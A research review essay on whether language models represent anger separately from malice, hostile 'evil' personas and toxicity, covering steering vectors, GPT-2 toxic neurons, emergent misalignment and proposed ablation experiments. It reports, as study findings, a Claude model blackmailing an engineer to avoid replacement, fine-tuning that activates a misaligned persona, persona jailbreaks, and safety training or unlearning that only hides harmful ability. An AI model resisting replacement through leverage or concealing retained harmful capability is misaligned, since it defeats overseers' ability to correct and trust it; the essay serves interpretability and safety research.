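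Other researchers have found similar features in smaller open models. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* describes features for villains and gaslighting in a Llama model and a Qwen model, found by fine-tuning each model on harmful data such as bad medical advice. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) compared directions for harmful behaviour across fine-tuned models. The directions from models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports and bad medical advice had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.81, so different kinds of bad training data can move a model in much the same direction.

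### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

The best-known account of how models produce abusive language concerns GPT-2 medium, a small 24-layer model with no assistant training. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) first trained a probe on about 562,000 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The probe was 94% accurate on held-out comments, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing what share of them were toxic.

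They then looked for feed-forward neurons whose output points in the same direction as the probe. Each neuron has a key vector, which determines how active it is, and a fixed value vector, which it scales by that activity and adds to the residual stream. If the stream is (3, 1) and the key is (1, 0), their dot product is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3, so the neuron adds three times its value vector to the stream, ignoring the model's activation function.

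Applying the model's last step to the value vectors showed which words they promote. One promotes swearwords along with "garbage" and "trash". Another promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", a third "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward", and a fourth sexual terms. "Toxicity" in this model is therefore a mixture of swearing, insults and sexual language. An angry person might call someone a shameful coward without swearing, and much sexual language has nothing to do with anger.

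The researchers tested these vectors by subtracting each one from the last layer's activations while the model continued 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit extremely toxic text. An automated tool scored the continuations. The toxicity score was 0.453 with no subtraction, 0.305 after subtracting a single neuron's value vector, and 0.245 after subtracting the probe's direction. The model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

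Next, they trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which Soligo and colleagues later used to make Gemma's responses calmer. Each training pair consisted of a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same Wikipedia sentence. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the toxic value vectors hardly changed. Instead, many tiny changes elsewhere in the model shifted the residual stream so that it activated the toxic neurons less.

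In the toy example, suppose training shifts the stream from (3, 1) to (0.3, 1). The neuron is unchanged, but it now adds only 0.3 times its value vector. Multiplying its key by 10 would bring its activity back to 3. When Lee and colleagues did this to seven toxic neurons in the real model, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, almost exactly its starting value.

The toxic neurons were less active after training, so this differs from the concealment that Sofroniew and colleagues warn about, in which a representation stays active but no longer shows in the text. However, the model kept the ability to write abuse, and a small edit brought the abuse back. Preference training may work differently in today's assistants, which are far larger and go through much more post-training.

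### Neurons as detectors of harmful text

Lee and colleagues needed labelled comments to find the toxic neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes a method that doesn't need labelled comments. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selects neurons in open models, using the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions of those passages, and a readout of what the neuron adds to the residual stream.

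These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, so they probably respond to more than particular words. They usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

"Harmful text" is also broader than abusive text. Instructions for an attack can be polite, so a good detector of harm may not detect hostility, let alone anger.

The passages that activate a neuron don't always show how it affects the model's output. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that makes "John" a more likely output, both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel's author. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name. Similarly, a neuron that activates on arguments might promote either insults or apologies,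 so researchers looking for anger neurons would have to check which it promotes.

The researchers also steered models with neurons' output vectors, which worked about as well as trained methods. To find the neurons behind the misbehaviour in emergently misaligned models, they compared each neuron with its counterpart in the base model. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already acquired in pretraining. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation that bad training data activates an existing character, and with the early appearance of the evil vector in OLMo 3.

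Shone and Dunlap found a result similar to the one in GPT-2. They examined models after "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### How the source texts differ

Each kind of direction comes from different texts, and each set of texts brings its own confounds.

| Representation | Source | Comparison | Where researchers read the activations |
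|---|---|---|---|
| Anger direction | Stories about characters who feel angry | Average over stories about all emotions | From the 50th token of each story |
| Evil persona vector | The model's answers when told to be evil | Its answers when told to be harmless | Whole answer |
| Toxic-persona feature | Misaligned models' responses to 44 questions | The original model's responses | Middle layer |
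| GPT-2 toxicity probe | Comments that people labelled toxic | Comments labelled non-toxic | Whole comment, last layer |

Researchers usually derive anger directions from stories about characters who feel an emotion, as in the Claude study and, more recently, *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026). Directions derived this way can include some hostility as well as anger. Subtracting the average over all emotions leaves most of that hostility in, because happy or grieving characters rarely accuse or threaten anyone. The ban on emotion words in the Claude stories may have made the problem worse, since the writer had to show anger through speech and behaviour.

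The evil vector has a different problem, because its comparison answers are actively kind. Suppose the first number in an activation measures malice and the second measures kindness, with evil answers at (2, 0) and comparison answers at (0, 2). The evil vector is the difference, (2, −2), so it measures a lack of kindness as much as malice. A curt answer at (0, 0) gets a higher reading than a kind one, even though it isn't malicious. Angry answers are usually unkind too, so they could raise the reading for the same reason.

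The evil vector also depends on how researchers elicit the persona. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried several methods for each persona. All of the methods produced vectors that could steer the model, but they brought out different facets of the persona. An evil vector based on cruel, gloating answers would probably have more in common with anger than one based on quiet fraud.

Researchers can find the toxic-persona feature without writing examples of villains, but the result still depends on the test questions and on how they interpret the features. Bad characters in fiction often use abusive language, so a feature that is active on their speech could represent the character, the wording or both. The persona jailbreaks are some evidence that it represents the character, since a request to play a role need not be abusive.

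*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) relies even more on interpretation. For each subject, the paper took the 200 features that misaligned training had strengthened most and the 200 it had weakened most, then selected from these by hand, favouring those with descriptions such as toxic content, a mocking tone or, among the weakened ones, empathy. A set chosen this way will look like a hostile persona whether or not the model represents those features as one character.

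Toxicity labels depend mostly on the words in a comment. A probe trained on them could respond to friendly swearing or sexual slang, and miss both the wallet advice and Claude's politely worded blackmail threat. Toxic comments are also probably angry more often than non-toxic ones, so the probe may partly detect anger.

The directions also come from different tokens and layers, so a difference between an anger direction and an evil vector could reflect only where researchers took the activations. The 53-trait study by Zeng and colleagues reduces this problem by extracting "angry" and "evil" with the same formula, each from the model's own answers to questions. However, its "angry" vector comes from a model told to be angry, so it is closer to a bad-tempered persona than to a character's reaction to a particular event.

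## Tests of whether anger is separate from hostility and toxicity

Researchers have four ways to test whether a model represents anger separately from malice and abusive language:

1. Measure the angle between the directions. Unrelated directions should be nearly at right angles.
2. Look for texts that raise the reading on one direction but not another, such as a furious complaint from someone who wishes nobody harm.
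3. Steer with each direction and compare what the model does.
4. Remove one direction and check whether the behaviour tied to another survives.

Removal is the most informative test because the others can't show what the model relies on, but it has the least evidence so far.

### Why the angle depends on the baseline

As with anger and joy earlier, the cosine similarity of anger and malice depends on what researchers subtract to make each direction. Suppose the three numbers in an activation measure how unpleasant a text is, how heated it is, and how much someone in it wants to cause harm. Angry texts average (2, 1, 0) and malicious texts average (2, 0, 1).

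| Baseline subtracted | Anger direction | Malice direction | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text, (0, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 1) | 0.8 |
| Unpleasant text in general, (2, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| Average of the two, (2, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5, −0.5) | (0, −0.5, 0.5) | −1 |

The activations are the same in every row, but anger and malice look nearly identical, unrelated or opposite depending on which baseline we subtract. The −1 in the last row is uninformative, because any two different averages give −1 when we subtract their midpoint. The baseline of unpleasant text suits the question best, because subtracting it removes the unpleasantness that anger and malice are already known to share.

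The same effect appears in real activations from a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), researchers made directions for four emotions in this model. At layer 24, the angry and happy directions had a cosine similarity of 0.69, which fell to −0.56 after the researchers removed the component that best summarised all four directions.

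When the researchers removed this component from the angry direction and steered with the remainder, the success rate for anger fell to 0.016, below the rate with no steering. Steering towards sadness worked about equally well with or without the component (0.65 to 0.70), because the sad direction contained little of it. The component made up 79 to 88% of the squared length of the other three directions.

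So the part of the angry direction that set it apart from happiness was not enough to make the model sound angry. The same could happen with anger and malice. A researcher might remove the component the two directions share and find that the remainders are at right angles, but the remaining "anger direction" might no longer produce anger.

Baselines also complicate comparisons with the pain direction. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) used neutral sentences as the baseline for its joy, anger and calm directions in Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine similarity with pain was 0.24 for joy, 0.16 for anger and 0.00 for calm.

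Pain probably looks more like joy than like anger in these numbers because the controls for the pain direction included angry sentences but no joyful ones, which removed most of what the direction shared with anger.

There may be no single toxicity direction to compare with anger. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) identifies the main toxic direction at each layer of GPT-2 and examines the words it promotes. These are mostly sexual terms at layer 3, mostly swearwords at layers 13 and 14, and single letters and common words such as "the" in the last two layers. An anger direction could therefore be close to the toxic direction at layer 14 but far from the one at layer 3.

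### Comparisons with refusal

A search of preprints found no study that reports the angle between an anger direction and an evil or toxicity direction, although one may exist. The closest studies compare emotions or personas with refusal, which many chat models also represent as a direction.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) compares a persona vector with the refusal direction at layer 20. Their cosine similarity was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, while random directions stayed within 0.05 of zero. The persona vector therefore points partly away from the refusal direction.

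Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, compared the refusal direction with a plane defined by a valence axis and an arousal axis. They found these axes using directions for 27 emotions, which they made from labelled Reddit comments. In Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal direction was at 86.5° to the plane (a cosine of about 0.06).

We can't combine these results to find the angle between anger and a hostile persona, because two directions that are both nearly perpendicular to a third can be at almost any angle to each other. If anger had a cosine similarity of 0.06 with refusal and the persona had one of −0.18, the similarity between anger and the persona could still be anything from −0.99 to 0.97.

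A right angle between two directions is weak evidence that they affect behavior separately. The arousal axis is almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, but adding arousal at a strength of 0.30 lowered the model's refusals of harmful requests from 86.5% to 59.5%. Random directions changed the rate by no more than 2 to 3 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues attribute this to the words that begin an answer. "I can't" appeared in 77.1% of Llama's refusals and in none of its compliant answers. Adding arousal made words such as "Here" more likely, and the model usually complies when its answer begins with "Here". To test this explanation, the researchers held the scores of 21 tokens typical of refusing or complying at their initial values throughout each answer. Refusals fell to 26.0% even without steering, while holding the scores of 21 random tokens had no effect.

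Two directions can be nearly perpendicular inside a model and still affect the same few words. Anger and toxicity could overlap in this way on swear words, since the anger direction in Claude and some of the toxic neurons in GPT-2 both promote them.

### Anger without malice

The clearest examples of anger without malice come from refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew and colleagues found the anger direction active while the model considered a request to exploit vulnerable gamblers and while it refused to help make children addicted. In the gambling transcript, the direction was somewhat less active during the refusal itself than while the model considered the request, and much less active when the model offered to help with something else.

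In both cases the model was protecting people, so the anger reading can rise without malicious behaviour. This is evidence against treating the anger direction as a detector of malice in the model, but it doesn't fully show that anger and hostility are separate, because the researchers reported no readings for a hostile-persona direction on these transcripts. That direction might also have been active, since the text is about someone trying to exploit vulnerable people.

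The size of the anger reading is also hard to judge because the published figures scale the colours separately for each transcript. A deep red in this transcript may mark a weaker reading than a pale red in one about a furious character.

The stories used to compute the anger direction also suggest that it contains little malice. Sofroniew and colleagues published five of the 1,200 angry stories, chosen at random, and none of the characters hurts or threatens anyone. They tear up a letter, kick over a toolbox, smash a mug or look for a lawyer's phone number. None of the five stories contains an obscenity, although the anger direction promotes one. The model probably learned to connect anger with swearing from its training data. Five stories are a small sample.

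Somebody is also usually at fault in these stories. The researchers used the same 100 premises for every emotion, and one is only that a neighbour's tree falls on someone's property. In the angry version, the neighbour had been promising to trim the tree but had done nothing after three requests. So the shared premises don't fully separate anger from the kinds of situation that cause it.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises this as a general objection, arguing that the Claude study's method can't distinguish representations of emotions from representations of the situations that accompany them. On this view, the direction active during the gambling request might represent something like "someone is treating people unfairly", and "anger" is just the closest emotion word.

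If that is right, a direction for unfair treatment and a direction for malicious characters would often be active together, because malicious characters treat people unfairly. They would still be different representations, since one represents an act and the other a kind of character. Texts about accidents or broken machines would be better for telling them apart than texts about deliberate wrongdoing, because accidents and broken machines can make people furious without anyone meaning harm.

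### Malice without anger

The reverse case would be a malicious but calm text. The politely worded blackmail threat from the steering studies comes close, because the anger reading was low while Claude wrote it. However, the separate anger deflection direction was active during a threat of this kind, so Claude may have represented anger as something the situation called for, even though the writing was calm.

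The readings from the preference experiment also offer weak evidence that the "hostile" direction responds to conflict and cruelty between people more than to misaligned behaviour in general. The reading was highest, at 0.029, for helping someone stalk a former partner. It was −0.003 for "accumulate resources and influence over time", which the researchers classed as misaligned, but higher for being interrupted (0.005) and for having one's competence questioned (0.007), neither of which involves doing anything wrong. The differences among the smaller readings are tiny, though, and an AI that accumulates influence need not be malicious.

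*Persona Non Grata* (2026) used three methods to give models a range of personas, including hot-tempered and calm ones, and compared how often attempts to get harmful answers succeeded. The table gives the success rate under each method.

| Persona | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile Aggressor | 39.8% | 39.5% | 13.8% |
| Calm Manipulator | 36.0% | 36.7% | 10.7% |
| Low Conscientiousness | 35.2% | 33.0% | 7.5% |
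| Quiet Idealist | 21.2% | 13.5% | 1.3% |

The Calm Manipulator gave harmful answers almost as often as the Volatile Aggressor, so a hot temper added little to the rate of harmful answers. This fits the idea that a model can behave badly without anger. But a merely careless persona gave harmful answers nearly as often as the manipulator, so the test doesn't measure malice very well. A model can give a harmful answer because its persona wants to hurt people or because it doesn't check what it is being asked.

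The study also doesn't measure anger inside the models. A Calm Manipulator could have an active anger direction that doesn't show in its tone. Measuring the anger direction while a model plays each persona would be a quick and fairly direct test. If the readings were high for the aggressor and near normal for the manipulator, while an evil persona vector was active for both, this would show that the two representations can vary separately, which the refusal transcripts only suggest.

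### What steering adds

The best steering contrast comes from the blackmail scenario, where strong anger steering made Claude throw away its leverage, while reducing nervousness made it blackmail Kyle calmly and describe using leverage for good outcomes as "strategic excellence". Simply adding more anger therefore does not make this model commit cold, planned wrongdoing.

Reduced nervousness is different from malice. Subtracting nervousness seems to have removed the model's hesitation, and the model already had a motive because it was threatened with replacement. A proper comparison would add an evil persona vector in the same scenario, but the published tests with persona vectors used other models and other questions.

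In those tests, adding a hostile-persona direction made models write like villains and recommend illegal acts on many subjects. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes persona vectors as "gateway features" because a model trained on insecure code can fit it more easily by shifting along an existing "evil" direction than by learning to write bad code without changing its other behavior.

If anger has a separate representation, it should affect behavior more narrowly than hostility or toxicity does, because people are usually angry at someone or about something. An angry model might insult the person it is angry at and still give honest advice about a lost wallet. Researchers could test this by steering a model with anger and asking it the 44 questions that OpenAI used to measure emergent misalignment. Those questions give the model no reason to be angry, so a large rise in malicious answers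 would be evidence against a separate representation.

Steering towards anger and steering towards a villain might have some of the same effects only because both move the model away from its usual character, which could weaken its good behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared the default Assistant with many roles and traits. Gemma's Assistant was close to "calm" and "methodical", and in both Gemma and Llama the Assistant was far from roles such as "zealot" and "narcissist". The overlap with the Assistant axis may be small, though. The persona vector that the refusal researchers tested had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to 0.13 with their version of the axis.

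Refusals provide only limited evidence that anger is separate from hostile personas. Sun and colleagues found that adding anger made Llama refuse more harmful requests, while the persona vector described above works against refusal, but anger was not the only emotion that increased refusals.

| Emotion added at a strength of 0.30 | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 86.5% |
| Fear | 92.5% |
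| Excitement | 93.8% |
| Joy | 95.5% |
| Anger | 97.5% |
| Disgust | 98.0% |
| Sadness | 98.5% |

The result for joy is surprising because joy is a high-arousal emotion, and adding arousal lowered refusals in the same model. The baseline probably explains it. The researchers made each emotion direction by subtracting neutral comments, so all six directions contain whatever distinguishes emotional comments from neutral ones. Before finding the arousal axis, they removed this common part by subtracting the average of the emotion directions. If the common part raises refusals, the 97.5% figure is very weak evidence about anger itself.

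Repeating the test with anger measured against the other emotions would show whether any of the effect is specific to anger. It would also help show whether anger contributes to refusals like the one in the gambling transcript or only accompanies them.

### The case against separation

Several findings suggest that anger and hostility are parts of one broad representation. The list of 171 emotion words includes "hostile", "hateful", "vindictive", "vengeful" and "spiteful", all of which involve ill will towards someone. In Claude, hostility clustered with anger. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, steering towards anger produced garbled profanity.

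*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) gives an example in which a reply from a model steered towards anger scored 0.91 for toxicity, compared with 0.41 without steering and 0.39 for a model steered towards joy. This is only one example, but the effect is in the direction most people would expect.

The clustering evidence is weak because the clusters are large and "hostile" here describes what a character feels. Anger could overlap heavily with feelings of hostility and still be separate from a malicious persona.

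The toxicity scores show that anger is enough to produce toxic text, but not that anger and toxicity are the same representation, since an angry writer uses words that a toxicity detector flags. The same study shows that cruelty can appear without anger. In a story written by the joyful model, the narrator sings and celebrates on hearing that a teacher has been rushed to hospital. The model was probably forcing a cheerful tone onto bad news rather than portraying a malicious narrator, but a reader would still find the result callous.

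A better argument against separation is that in most human writing, people who want to hurt someone are angry at them, and people who swear at someone are often angry too. A model with limited capacity could therefore represent anger, hostility and toxicity together and use context to distinguish them. But such a model would be poor at predicting text about con artists, polite threats and friends who insult each other for fun, all of which appear often in books and online.

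Anger and malice probably overlap partially, with a shared component for conflict between people and a separate component for each. The speech model suggests that the shared component may account for most of the effect, but measuring how much requires removal experiments.

### Attempts to remove one and keep the other

The search for direct comparisons also found no study that tests whether a hostile persona or toxic text remains after an anger direction is removed, or the reverse. Tagliabue and colleagues removed an anger-like direction, but their result can't settle this because the replies they tested contained little anger or hostility to begin with.

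Researchers have run this kind of test between emotions. In *Centered Ablation* (2026), they used stories about happy, sad, angry and frightened characters, with 120 stories for each emotion. They made each direction by comparing an emotion's stories with those for the other three. They then removed the direction for one emotion and asked the model for two kinds of new story:

- The main character feels the emotion whose direction they removed. The emotion should disappear from the story.
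- The main character feels one of the other three emotions. That emotion should survive.

They also used a measure that doesn't require the model to write anything, running existing stories through it and counting how often removing an emotion changed the most likely next word. Ideally, removing anger should change many predictions in angry stories and few in the others. They applied this measure to all four emotions in eight models, and the same design would work for anger and malice.

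It is hard to tell whether an emotion remains after removal. Even without any removal, the judge in this study detected the intended emotion in only 57% of stories in the hardest case and 93% in the easiest. It often confused fear with nervousness, and happiness with pride. A judge would probably have as much trouble telling an angry character from a hostile one.

*From Directions to Cones* (2025) searched for a toxicity direction using 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about minority groups but couldn't find a valid one. When the difference in means between the two sets was removed, the model stopped saying outright that it could not respond, but it still declined to write toxic text. The direction seems to have included part of how the model refuses, which is plausible because chat models learn to refuse when they see such statements. Removing a second candidate direction made the output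 unintelligible.

Toxicity may also be spread across several parts of a model. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) found that removing some of a model's toxic vectors left others that could still combine to produce toxic text. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) describes edits to different parts of small models. Editing the feed-forward sublayers lowered detected toxicity by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 points in Llama 3.2 3B. Editing only the attention sublayers sometimes raised it, by 4.6 and 3.6 points.

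These results make a removal test easy to misread. If researchers removed a toxicity direction and the model could still write an angry character, this could be because anger is separate from toxicity or because the removal left most of the toxicity in place. Before concluding that anger is separate, they would have to show that the model could no longer write toxic text.

### An experiment that would decide it

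Qwen3-8B would be a good model for a decisive test. Researchers have already used a single method to extract vectors for "angry", "evil" and "impolite" from it, and it was among the models in the pain study and in the work on valence and arousal. Comparing the three existing vectors would be easy, but they come from a model told to play each role, so the "angry" and "evil" vectors might each mix anger with malice.

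A better design would vary the three properties independently:

1. Write passages in which someone reacts to a bad event, such as a tree falling on their roof. Make the person angry or composed, give them a wish to hurt someone or no such wish, and have them use abusive or clean language. This gives eight versions of each event.
2. Find the anger direction by subtracting the average of the four composed versions from the average of the four angry ones. Do the same for malice and abusive language.
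3. Remove each direction in turn while the model performs three tasks on new events. It writes about a furious person who wishes nobody harm and doesn't swear, it writes about a composed person who plans to hurt someone, and it continues a good-humoured conversation full of obscenities.
4. Repeat the tasks with random directions, adjusted so that each removal disturbs the activations by the same amount.

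The eight versions solve most of the baseline problem. Half of the angry passages are malicious, and so are half of the composed ones, so malice largely cancels out when we subtract one average from the other. Abusive language cancels out in the same way. Every passage also describes a bad event, which keeps general unpleasantness roughly constant, although a furious reaction can make the same event seem worse.

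The researchers could borrow a method from Khan and colleagues for the random controls. Khan and colleagues adjusted the size of the removal separately for each example, halving the range of possible sizes 16 times to match the disturbance to a target. They used 50 random controls for each model, enough to show how much the effect varies by chance.

If the three properties are separate, each removal should damage one task and leave the other two about as good as under the random controls. If anger and malice share one representation, removing either direction should damage both the furious story and the composed plan to hurt someone. It's also possible that removing anger would spoil the plan while removing malice would leave the furious story intact. That would suggest that the model uses its representation of anger to write malicious characters but doesn't need its representation of malice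 to write angry ones.

After removing anger, the researchers should check that the model also struggles to write "furious" and "irate" characters. If it doesn't, the removal has probably missed a second copy of the same information. They should count refusals separately, so that they don't mistake a refusal to write about a plan to hurt someone for an inability to do so. They should also score anger, harmful intent and abusive language with three different questions, because a single toxicity score would combine them.

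The same three directions would make insult experiments easier to interpret. Researchers could see whether an insult had raised the reading for anger, ill will or only abusive language. They could then remove that direction to test whether the model's reply depended on it.
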